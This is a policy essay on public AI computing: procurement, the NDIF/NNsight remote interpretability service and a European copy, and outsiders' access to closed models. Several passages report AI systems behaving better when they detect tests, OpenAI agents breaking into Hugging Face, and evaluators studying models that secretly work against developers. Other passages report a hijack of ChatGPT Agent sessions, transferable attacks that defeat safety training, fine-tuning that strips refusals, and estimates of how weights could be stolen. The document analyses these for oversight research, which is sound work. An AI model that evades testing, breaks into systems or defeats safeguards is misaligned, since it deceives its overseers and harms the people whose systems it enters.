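Davies and Vipra warn that public computing can end up subsidizing companies that already dominate the market. A government that wants AI machines has few sellers to choose from, and some interviewees thought that asking explicitly for AI hardware weakened its bargaining position further. Vouchers may only help large domestic companies buy from large foreign ones. Many governments also rely on hardware suppliers for staff training, so their staff learn to use those suppliers' software.

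The best reply is that research can be worth its price even if the seller makes too much profit. A study that costs $5 million and returns $10 million to society is still a good use of public money if $1 million of the cost is excess profit, as long as nobody offers the same computing for less. Research purchases are also too small for this industry to decide who dominates the chip market. Nagar and Eaves attribute the equivalent of 5,000 H100s to the American pilot, which would cost $150 million at $30,000 each.

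By the same reasoning, they won't break up that dominance either. Davies and Vipra accept that governments may have to work with the leading suppliers for now, and recommend competition policy alongside public computing. Their concern about dependence is harder to answer, because a facility whose programs run only on Nvidia's chips will have little choice of supplier when it next needs machines, whatever Nvidia charges. Renting doesn't avoid this if the cloud company uses the same chips.

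### What a tender can require

A tender, which is a public invitation to suppliers to bid for a contract, can describe the work a machine must do instead of naming a chip. For interpretability, the machine might have to load a model with 2.1 TB of weights, record activations from any layer, and train a specified autoencoder within a set time. Bidders would run these tests on their own hardware before the award. The government would then compare their costs over five years, including power and maintenance, so a server with a low purchase price could lose if its maintenance contract were expensive.

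To keep the software open, the tender could require the test programs to run on PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for AI, without code that works on only one company's chips. It could also require suppliers to publish their changes to the software under an open licence. Open software matters because a facility's software often outlives its hardware. Davies and Vipra report that old software has often constrained the supercomputing centre in Edinburgh for longer than its choice of machines has, and that the US Department of Energy's emphasis on portable programs made several changes of hardware easier. A tender can't make Nvidia open CUDA, the proprietary software that many AI programs use to run on its GPUs, but Davies and Vipra suggest that regulators might require fair access to it.

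Dividing the contract into separate parts, or lots, gives other chip makers a chance to win some of it. A facility could spend 80% of its budget on its main system and reserve 20% for a different vendor, or set aside some capacity to test new hardware from small companies. But each additional kind of chip needs its own maintenance and expertise, and Davies and Vipra acknowledge that too many systems can make a facility less useful. In a facility with 80 GPUs, a second vendor would supply only 16, and the extra upkeep would probably outweigh the benefit. A facility with 1,000 GPUs would get 200 from the second vendor, enough to support serious research and to make a threat to buy elsewhere next time credible.

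Contracts for rented machines should fix the price or cap increases, and require the provider to let researchers package their programs in a standard format that runs on other clouds. They should also settle the cost of moving data out. In the earlier example, saving activations from all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model took 1.3 PB. If the provider charged 5 cents per gigabyte, moving them to another provider would cost $65,000, and a small research group might stay with an expensive provider to avoid the bill.

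Suppliers will lobby for terms that suit them, and they often know more about the technology than the officials who write the tender. Davies and Vipra propose published criteria for decisions, a waiting period before officials can take jobs with suppliers, and independent advisory bodies that include academics, civil society and smaller companies. Researchers who will use the machines should help write the tests, because a supplier can easily meet a requirement for peak speed with a machine that is slow at saving activations.

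## How a shared service lets researchers work inside a large open model

A researcher who works in short steps leaves GPUs idle between them, and a colleague studying the same model needs another copy on separate GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) avoids this by keeping one copy of the model in memory and running many people's experiments on it. Unlike a chatbot, NDIF lets researchers read and change the model's activations.

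David Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston built NDIF with the $9 million grant that the NSF announced in 2024. Bau (2024) explains in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that most academics can't, in practice, do research on open-weight models with more than about 100 billion parameters because the hardware and engineering are too demanding. NDIF's first goal was to solve the engineering problem once for everyone.

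### One experiment from start to finish

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library that extends PyTorch. In the earlier example, overwriting three values inside Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer from "truth" to "lie".

The researcher names the model, and NNsight downloads an outline of it, with the name and shape of every part but none of the 16 GB of weights. Her code can now refer to any layer, although her laptop can't run the model. Inside a marked block of code, she writes two instructions, one to set the three values at the last token to 10 and one to save the model's output. Python normally runs each line as soon as it reaches it, but in the version Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight only records the lines in this block. It can also test them on empty placeholders of the right shape, which catches many mistakes before she sends anything.

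The record is an intervention graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also treat the model's own computation as a graph, in which arrows show which operation uses which value. The researcher's graph connects to it in two ways. A "getter" passes a value from the model to her code, and a "setter" passes a value back. Here a getter fetches the input to part of the MLP, her code overwrites three of the numbers, and a setter puts the result back. Another getter collects the output. The only restriction is that a change can't depend on something the model computes later. She can't use activations from layer 20 to alter layer 5 in the same run, because the model has already finished with layer 5.

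NNsight converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF, where it joins the queue for Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are already in GPU memory. When her turn comes, the server attaches her operations to the model, runs the model on her prompt and keeps only what she asked to save. Her laptop downloads this output and looks up the most probable next token, which is "lie".

A researcher can run the same code on her own GPU by removing the instruction to run it remotely. She can therefore develop a method on a small model and try it on a large one. Switching between model families takes more work because developers name the same parts differently. *nnterp* (2025) presents an add-on to NNsight that standardises the names for 21 families, though its developers were still working out how to support NDIF.

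NDIF has to split Llama 3.1 405B across several GPUs, each of which holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph. If the researcher's code needs an activation whose parts are on different GPUs, the software joins the parts, applies her operation and divides the result again. She can therefore write the experiment as if the model were on one device.

### Several users and one copy

One user's changes must not affect the next user's results. Changes to activations last for a single run because the server applies them to the computation, not to the stored model. Users can also change the weights, but only in a copy. NDIF relies on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models, to control who may use each model. NNsight has to download the model's outline from there, so a researcher whom the developer hasn't approved can't send a request.

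Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, has a similar purpose. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it lets researchers run any code inside the model, so sharing a copy is unsafe and each researcher needs their own. For a model the size of Llama 405B, each copy would need eight large GPUs. An intervention graph contains only operations that NNsight recognises, which makes sharing a model safer.

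In the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, requests for the same model ran one after another. They simulated up to 100 people who each asked for the activations of a random layer in Llama 3.1 8B, and the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of people. That is what one would expect from a queue:

wait for the last user = number of requests × time per request

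A typical intervention on 32 short prompts takes about 2 seconds to run on Llama 3.1 70B. If 100 people each sent one at the same moment, the last would wait a little over three minutes. That would be a nuisance for someone who works in short steps, but it is far shorter than the two or three days that some academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey waited for a GPU. The developers also planned to run several users' prompts through the model together, applying each user's changes only to that user's prompts.

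### Why the results should be small

Running an experiment remotely saves little time if the researcher then has to download most of the model's activations. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Suppose she wants to study 500 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. At 2 bytes per number, one list per layer and token takes

126 × 16,384 × 500,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.06 TB

The download would take nine and a half hours at 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests. But the experiment may need only one score per prompt, such as how much more likely the model is to give one answer than another. If the server computes the scores, the researcher downloads 500 numbers, or 2 kilobytes.

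The server can also do some training. A researcher can group many runs into a single request, so that later runs use the results of earlier ones without any data passing over the internet. One example in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' paper trains a linear probe this way. Only the probe's weights have to leave the server. A yes-or-no probe on one layer of Llama 405B has about 16,400 weights, or 66 kilobytes at 4 bytes each.

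This works when the researcher knows in advance which number she wants. Early in a project she often doesn't, and would rather have the activations on her own disk to analyze in several ways. She can still limit the download by choosing one layer or a few tokens. One layer's activations for all 500 prompts take up 16 GB, which would download in less than five minutes at the same speed.

Because downloads are small, a host could also limit how much data leaves the server. Bau suggests this could make theft of the weights slow and easy to notice, which would matter mainly for closed models.

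### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used activation patching to measure the speed of remote experiments. In this common method, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from their paper, Llama 3.1 8B reads "The Louvre is located in the city of" and predicts "Paris". If the researcher replaces an early activation for "Louvre" with the one for "Colosseum" from a similar sentence, the model predicts "Rome". This suggests that the activation carries information about which building the sentence describes.

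They timed a batch of 32 prompts on a cluster node with four H100s and then through NDIF. The last column of the table, calculated from their times, gives the number of runs after which the researcher would have been better off with her own node.

| Model | Loading on own node | Set-up with NDIF | One run on own node | One run with NDIF | Runs before own node is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
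| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 9 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s | about 114 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that NDIF saves time for models with 3 billion parameters or more, but this is true only if the time to load the model is counted. The run itself was slower through NDIF for every model they tested, because the request and the results must cross a network. A researcher who loads a 70-billion-parameter model once and patches it a thousand times would finish sooner on her own node.

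But the table's comparison starts once she has a node, so it leaves out the time she would spend in the cluster's queue, which could easily be longer than everything else combined. It also stops at 70 billion parameters, whereas NDIF is most useful for models that don't fit on an ordinary node. The tests show that using a shared copy adds less than a second to each run, but not how much time she saves over a whole project.

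Petals, an older system, splits a large model among volunteers' computers, each of which runs a few layers and passes the activations to the next. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran Petals and NDIF on the same GPU, Petals was about as fast at ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because Petals can't run the researcher's code on its servers and has to send the activations to her computer to be changed and returned. For a 1,000-token prompt and a width of 8,192, one layer's activations take up 16 MB, so at 60 megabytes per second the round trip adds more than half a second to each intervention. But her code never runs on anyone else's machine, which avoids the safety problem.

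### A trial in Europe

Anyone may copy NDIF's code and set up a similar service. A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did so in 2025, using a single server with eight RTX A6000 GPUs. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes the six-week trial. Twenty-nine researchers applied, and the team chose 16, from seven countries, partly based on whether the server could handle their experiments.

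The trial showed that a small university can run such a service. The official instructions worked, and the system stayed up even on its busiest day, when it received over 700 requests. Researchers mostly patched activations and looked at what the model would have predicted at intermediate layers. They used GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 more than the 70-billion-parameter version. This is a little surprising because the service's main attraction is access to large models, but people may well have been learning the software on the small ones first.

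Users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations, models sometimes froze, and experiments on a model split across several GPUs occasionally crashed when reading its weights. The service had no built-in support for training sparse autoencoders remotely, although many applicants had planned to work with them.

The server also used its memory poorly, because two models couldn't share a GPU. GPT-2 had one GPU, the 8-billion-parameter model had two and the largest had five. At 16 bits per parameter, the three sets of weights add up to about 158 GB, or 41% of the server's 384 GB. Activations needed some of the remainder, but much of it was probably unused. On its busiest day, the server received 700 requests, or about one every two minutes. If each had taken 5 seconds, the server would have been busy for about an hour that day. A service that always has a model ready needs many users to keep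 its GPUs busy.

Heithoff and colleagues report high user satisfaction, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. About half of the respondents estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Based on these shares, there were probably six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few users gave feedback. Researchers who didn't respond may have been less enthusiastic.

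The team also tried to run the software on a shared cluster at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Most of the code worked on the cluster's AMD chips with minor changes, but the cluster's rules were harder to deal with. Administrators did not allow the packaging software that NDIF depends on, because it requires privileges that ordinary users don't have. Jobs also had to end after a fixed time, which doesn't suit a service that has to keep a model loaded. Governments that want to offer this kind of access on an existing supercomputer will therefore have to set aside some nodes for it permanently.

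### Public services that return text

Other publicly funded organisations now run open-weight models for researchers, but mostly for use as tools. Argonne National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, launched such a service in May 2026. It offers researchers at several national laboratories models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as some of Argonne's own. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) describes the access as "cloud-like" and gives examples such as predicting disruptions in fusion experiments and filtering data from particle colliders. Nothing in the article suggests that users can read or change activations. Argonne could offer this without announcing it, but the service appears to give researchers only a model's output.

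Dutch universities have built several services of the same kind. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop in Delft, describes most of them as small. Nebula, at VU Amsterdam, has two GPUs and handles up to about 35 people at once. TULIP, at Delft University of Technology, has three GPUs. SURF, the national computing organisation for Dutch education and research, is testing a larger service called AI Hub, which can suspend a model when nobody needs it. Users reach all three through a programming interface, and Nebula also has a web page.

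These services exist mainly to protect data and reduce dependence on commercial providers. One institution at the workshop counted about 3.5 million requests a month from its network to commercial AI services, and some may contain confidential interviews or student work. A service under the university's control also lets researchers keep using the same version of a model until they finish a study. That benefits any research on models, but it doesn't let researchers see what happens between the input and the output.

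Text-only services are cheaper to run for many users because their software handles many requests at once and discards intermediate values as soon as possible. Newer software may reduce this advantage. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) presents DMI-Lib, a system that copies activations out of a model while the model serves users at high speed. DMI-Lib slowed the service by less than 7%, and comparable tools caused delays 2 to 15 times as long. If these results hold up in ordinary use, Argonne or SURF could offer activations to researchers without buying many more GPUs. But DMI-Lib was built to observe a model, so experiments that change activations would still need a tool like NNsight.

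### What NDIF offers in 2026

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF originally planned to use DeltaAI, a newer supercomputer there, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, but NDIF's *The Fabric* now names Delta and lists H200 and A40 nodes. An unofficial copy of the project's home page, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each. The total of 32 GPUs is fewer than the 40 H100s at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

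Most of the capacity for very large models is in the H200 node, which has 1,128 GB of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, takes 671 GB at 8 bits, so the node can't hold both at once. NDIF's home page lists smaller Llama models as "hot" and these two as "warm", which presumably means NDIF loads them on request. Mistral Large 4 would fit only at 8 bits, leaving less than 80 GB for everything else.

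The service is free. A researcher creates an account, receives a key and can start with a ready-made notebook from NDIF's *Get Started* page. People who don't program can run simpler experiments in a web application called Workbench. Researchers need a US affiliation or a US collaborator to use NDIF's machines, but anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. An independent researcher in Europe would need to find a US collaborator or get access to a service like eDIF.

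It is hard to tell how many people use NDIF. On its home page, NDIF reports more than 110 papers and more than 1,200 members of an online discussion group, and on its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* page it claims over 100 universities and laboratories. None of these is a count of active users. Some of the papers used only NNsight, possibly on the researchers' own GPUs, so the paper count is a better measure of how much the software is used than of how much the shared machines are. The most useful figures for judging the grant would be how many people run experiments each month, how many GPU-hours they use, and how many study models too big for their own laboratories.

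The age of the available models is another concern. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and both are well behind the best open-weight models of 2026. The National Research Platform, an American academic network that offers models through an ordinary text interface, lists one with a trillion parameters and another with 744 billion in its *Available Models*. Older models can still be good subjects, but researchers can't use Llama 3.1 to study a behaviour that only appeared in the latest ones. On request, NDIF also loads models that aren't listed on its home page, including checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, but its hardware limits how large they can be.

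### Work that doesn't fit

A shared copy suits short experiments better than long jobs such as building a set of features for a large model. Computing a billion tokens of activations from a 70-billion-parameter model would take the 78 H100-hours calculated earlier, or about ten hours on eight GPUs. In a queue that handles one request at a time, that job would keep everyone else from using the model until the next day. A service can split the job into small pieces and run them at night, or refuse it and send the researcher to an ordinary cluster.

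The second option is probably better, because the job also needs storage. NDIF keeps results until the user's computer collects them, but this job requires holding 16.4 TB for weeks while several autoencoders train on one layer's activations. After training an autoencoder, the researcher could use it on NDIF. One with 65,536 features takes up about 2 GB, and a single request can pass activations through it and return only the relevant features.

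Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, is possible on a small scale. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show how to train a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the behaviour of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Theirs is attached to one layer of Llama 3.1 70B. With a width of 8,192 and an inner size of 4, it has

2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536 weights

which anyone could store and send by email. Retraining all of the model's weights needs many more GPUs and produces a new model, which can't share memory with the original. A researcher who wants to plant a hidden behaviour this way has to do the training elsewhere. She might then ask NDIF to load the result.

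Some fast software also hides values that researchers want to see. Modern programs often use Flash Attention, a method that never stores the full table of how strongly each token draws on the others. *nnterp* notes that NNsight can't read these values when a model uses Flash Attention, so researchers who need them must choose slower software. They may also have to wait for better tools to study the newest designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, in which a router decides which sub-networks process each token. *nnterp* lists standard access to the router's scores as future work.

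The future of the service depends on funding for staff as much as for machines. Besides five professors, NDIF lists three software engineers and an outreach manager. At $150,000 each, the salary assumed earlier for cluster staff, these four would cost $600,000 a year. At Lenovo's prices, an H200 server costs about $165,000 a year, excluding staff. The team has to keep the service running, adapt it to each new model and help users, and it would have to do most of this even with only one server.

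NSF announced the size of the grant but no end date, and NDIF has not explained on its website how it will pay these people after the grant ends. If the money stopped, researchers would still have NNsight, and another institution could set up the server software, as Ansbach did. Heithoff and colleagues had secured support from their institutions to keep their server open to selected users after the trial, and were negotiating for access to H200s, but they were still looking for grants.

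## Why closed models stay out of reach and what government could do about it

NDIF can't load Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights in-house. In late 2026 both companies were letting a few outside evaluators work with their internal systems, on terms the companies largely set. Governments could try to widen that access through a secure research facility, their own purchases or the law.

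### What different studies need

Most studies don't need unrestricted access to a model, which would include a copy of its weights. Tools like NNsight let researchers read and change activations, compute gradients and train small additions to a model while the weights stay on someone else's server.

A researcher may also want other versions of the model. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists smaller and larger models from the same family, earlier releases, and the base model, the model before its developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse requests. A developer can offer the base model through a programming interface without releasing its weights. Companies often withdraw older models, so a researcher can lose access to a model partway through a study.

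| Question | Access it needs | Could an open-weight model stand in? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a product give some groups of users worse answers? | queries to a version that doesn't change | no |
| Does a model notice tests and behave differently in them? | activations, with the ability to change them | only to study the general phenomenon |
| Can a computed string of characters defeat its safety training? | gradients | often, because such attacks can carry over |
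| Did safety training remove a dangerous ability or only hide it? | fine-tuning, or a version without refusal training | no |
| When in training did a behaviour appear? | training checkpoints, and ideally the data | only for general patterns, if the developer published checkpoints |
| Did the model refuse, or did a filter block the request? | the model without its filters | no |

The third row is based on attacks, cited by Casper and colleagues, that researchers computed on an open-source model and then used successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. These materials help an auditor decide where to look and trace a problem to its source.

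One of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, she can only collect individual cases in which it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether a user had called herself conservative or liberal. In practice the classifier would rarely fail, because a model that can repeat what the user said must still hold that information somewhere. It would be more useful to change the activations that represent the user's politics and see whether the model's advice changes. For that, the auditor needs access to the running model, not just a recording of its activations.

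*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for asking for less access, because queries show how a system behaves, the same tests work on any model, and developers run fewer risks than with deeper access. The paper therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and leaves open when auditors need more. A regulator may well be able to use queries to find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not why. Commercial interfaces lacked the depth and flexibility for that kind of research, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which cites Bucknall and Trager's 2023 work on the access researchers need.

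Access also has to last long enough. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* treats the time allowed for an evaluation separately from access to the model and information about it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI with a researcher from another non-profit. They started with two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators admitted that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. By comparison, the median academic project in Hao and colleagues' survey took about four months.

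### The companies' reasons

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, another evaluator, lets OpenAI withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. Companies also worry that people will misuse their models.

RAND, an American research institute, examined the risk of theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It counted 38 ways to steal weights and recommended that developers keep few copies and let few people near them. Sending a copy to every interested university would go against that advice. But a researcher doesn't need a copy. If the host limits how much each project can export, as Bau suggests,

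days to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ (number of projects × daily limit per project)

A closed model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits. If each project could export only 10 MB a day, one thief would need 200,000 days, or nearly 550 years, to copy the model. A hundred projects working together would need five and a half years, or 16 months for a 4-bit copy. The limit would still let a project export about 150 linear probes a day for a model like Llama 405B, but a 2 GB autoencoder would have to stay on the server, where other researchers could use it too.

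A thief might hope to work out the weights from the activations instead. Casper and colleagues warn that some of the values researchers ask for could make this possible. In the simplest case, part of a layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

If *x* and *y* each have 8,192 numbers, someone who records both for 8,192 suitably varied inputs can solve for all 67 million weights in the weight matrix *W*. At 2 bytes per number, the recordings take up 268 MB, twice the 134 MB of the matrix itself. Exporting activations therefore doesn't get around the export limit, provided the host applies the limit to everything that leaves the server.

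Export limits don't stop a hacker who takes over the server, and each outside organisation with an account gives hackers another target. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to models that were already public and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. Employees pose similar risks, and Casper and colleagues think confidentiality contracts and enforceable rules could reduce the risk from auditors to about the level of the risk from employees.

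Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because details such as the number of layers in a model and their width fit in a text message. Anyone who can read activations layer by layer will learn both. A closed model may also contain a new kind of attention or a better way to combine sub-networks, which rivals could copy without stealing the weights. Some of this leaks anyway when researchers change employers, and the developers of open-weight models publish their designs. Still, a financial auditor can deliver a useful opinion without revealing a client's secrets, while an interpretability researcher produces an explanation of how the model works, which may reveal them.

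The danger of misuse depends on the type of access. Reading activations gives researchers little ability to do harm beyond what any customer has, so misuse isn't a reason to withhold them. Gradients help researchers find prompts that defeat the safety training, and these might also work on the public version. Fine-tuning is riskier still. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid safety training. This is a reason to restrict fine-tuning and versions without refusal training to a few vetted projects, and to keep the altered models on the developer's servers.

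Engineering cost is a weaker objection. Anthropic already has an internal system for its own interpretability researchers, and OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its programming interface. Opening such systems to outsiders would take work, and Casper and colleagues say that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface is an open research problem. But a model the size of Mistral Large 4 fits on eight B300s, which cost about $670,000 a year to rent around the clock at Nebius's October price. A company unwilling to cover that could ask a research funder to pay.

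### What outsiders get

Most academics can see only the text that closed models produce. OpenAI has offered free ChatGPT access to up to 100,000 academics, which may help with their writing and programming but leaves the weights closed. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program has given safety researchers credits for the company's ordinary programming interface. When Anthropic first announced its fellowship in AI safety, it expected fellows to work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, so even researchers it funds don't necessarily have access to Claude's internals.

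Deeper access goes to specialist organisations. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic began by giving six employees of the outside evaluator METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. Evaluators on a lower tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

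However, even METR cannot see the model's architecture. This may not matter much for an assessment of company practices, but an interpretability researcher can hardly work without that information, because she has to know which layers exist before she can choose one.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

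The work of the fourth organisation, Goodfire, comes closest to the research academics would like to do. Its interpretability researchers will analyse models while OpenAI trains them. Goodfire will publish its findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's staff. Mother Jones calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

Apollo's terms are more specific. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo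 may talk to, and an employee wouldn't face that restriction.

Government institutes also depend on the companies' consent. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on websites, and combined them with another technique to take control of the agent's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI benefited from this work and may well want more, but it is free to end the agreement.

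None of these arrangements lets a university group apply to study its own question. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an earlier programme that did more for academics, in which Meta gave researchers at universities, government bodies and civil society groups access to OPT-175B, one of the largest language models of 2022. The paper supports such privileged access but raises the question of how to keep it from going mainly to institutions that are already well connected. This is likely to happen when each company picks a handful of evaluators.

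### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Some outside researchers do get access to AI companies' internal information. For its most detailed review of Anthropic in 2026, METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees between mid-August and late October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

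METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

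Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster. The second argument is worth taking seriously because a faster race would worsen the risks METR studies. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the redactions.

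The access was still useful. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated how fast research was accelerating. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers with only the public report had no good way to discover this.

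Redaction on this scale would do more damage to an interpretability paper. People who trust METR can use its judgement without seeing all the evidence, but they can do little with a paper that reports a mechanism its authors are not allowed to describe. Academic studies might face less redaction, though, because METR was asking about one of the company's most commercially sensitive subjects. An explanation of how a model recognises a dangerous request probably reveals less to competitors.

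### Whether open-weight models are good enough

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap hardly matters for research on how language models in general do arithmetic or keep track of a conversation. The models on NDIF's home page are about two years old, so its users lose far more time to limited hardware and the work of adding new models than to some companies keeping their weights secret. Public money can shorten the delay caused by hardware and setup without any company's permission.

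Open-weight models also allow experiments that a company would be reluctant to permit on its own models. A researcher can train away a model's refusals, plant a hidden behaviour, or publish every detail of its circuits.

But Epoch AI's estimate is about capability. Two models with the same test scores may differ in their training data, the requests they were trained to refuse, and the filters their developers placed around them. This matters most for safety research, which often studies those differences.

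In 2025, for example, Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described internal features that were active when the model seemed to recognise a test. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in certain tests. If the finding is right, the model behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested, so ordinary safety tests would make it look safer than it was. Outsiders could not check the finding on Sonnet 4.5. They could look for similar features in an open-weight model, but finding them would only make Anthropic's claim more plausible, and failing to find them wouldn't refute it. The same is true of the "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

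Open-weight models are good enough for most basic research and for developing methods. But studying them can't settle claims about a particular closed model, and the people who rely on that model may need those claims settled.

Developers could also stop releasing open-weight models. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane predicted in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022) that companies would become less and less willing to let others download their large models. They were right about the leading American companies' best models but didn't foresee how many strong models other developers would release. If those developers stopped, academics would keep the weights they have, but these would fall further behind closed models each year.

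### A secure research facility

Statistical agencies have long let researchers use data that they may not take home. The US Census Bureau runs secure research centres with universities and other partners. A researcher submits a project, passes a background check and swears an oath of confidentiality. She works with the records on the Bureau's computers, and staff check her results before she may take them away. If she discloses confidential data, she faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

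Casper and colleagues propose something similar for AI auditors, who would work on the developer's premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They also mention that the developer could spare outsiders most of the travel by giving them a mock version of the model, on which to write and test their experiments, and then running the finished code on the real one. In interpretability, an open-weight model could often serve as the mock version.

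The Census Bureau has its data because the law requires people to answer its questions, but no government has a similar claim to the weights of a closed model such as Claude. Without an agreement with a developer, a facility would have no closed model to offer.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the National AI Research Resource, the American programme for research computing, build a platform giving academics access to both models hosted by the programme and models on their developers' own servers. Researchers could spend their public computing budgets on either. The platform would support interpretability and fine-tuning, require a separate application for models that are easy to misuse, and monitor for suspicious activity. To persuade companies to take part, the programme could pay them and maintain high security standards. It could start with models built by academics to show that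 the system works.

RAND advises limiting the number of copies of a model's weights, which is a reason to leave them with the developer. A government copy would give attackers another target. RAND's report sets out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, and no ordinary university computing centre comes close to that level. Instead of holding a copy, the government could choose the researchers, pay for the machine time and settle disputes, while the developer runs the experiments.

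Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data and programs hidden even from the machine's owner. It could hide the weights from the researcher and the details of her test from the developer. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, has used an enclave in an audit involving Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment for this work and refuses cash from the leading AI companies, although it accepts credits for their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could finance audits through a common fund. Public funding would be a simpler way to keep auditors from depending on money from the companies they audit.

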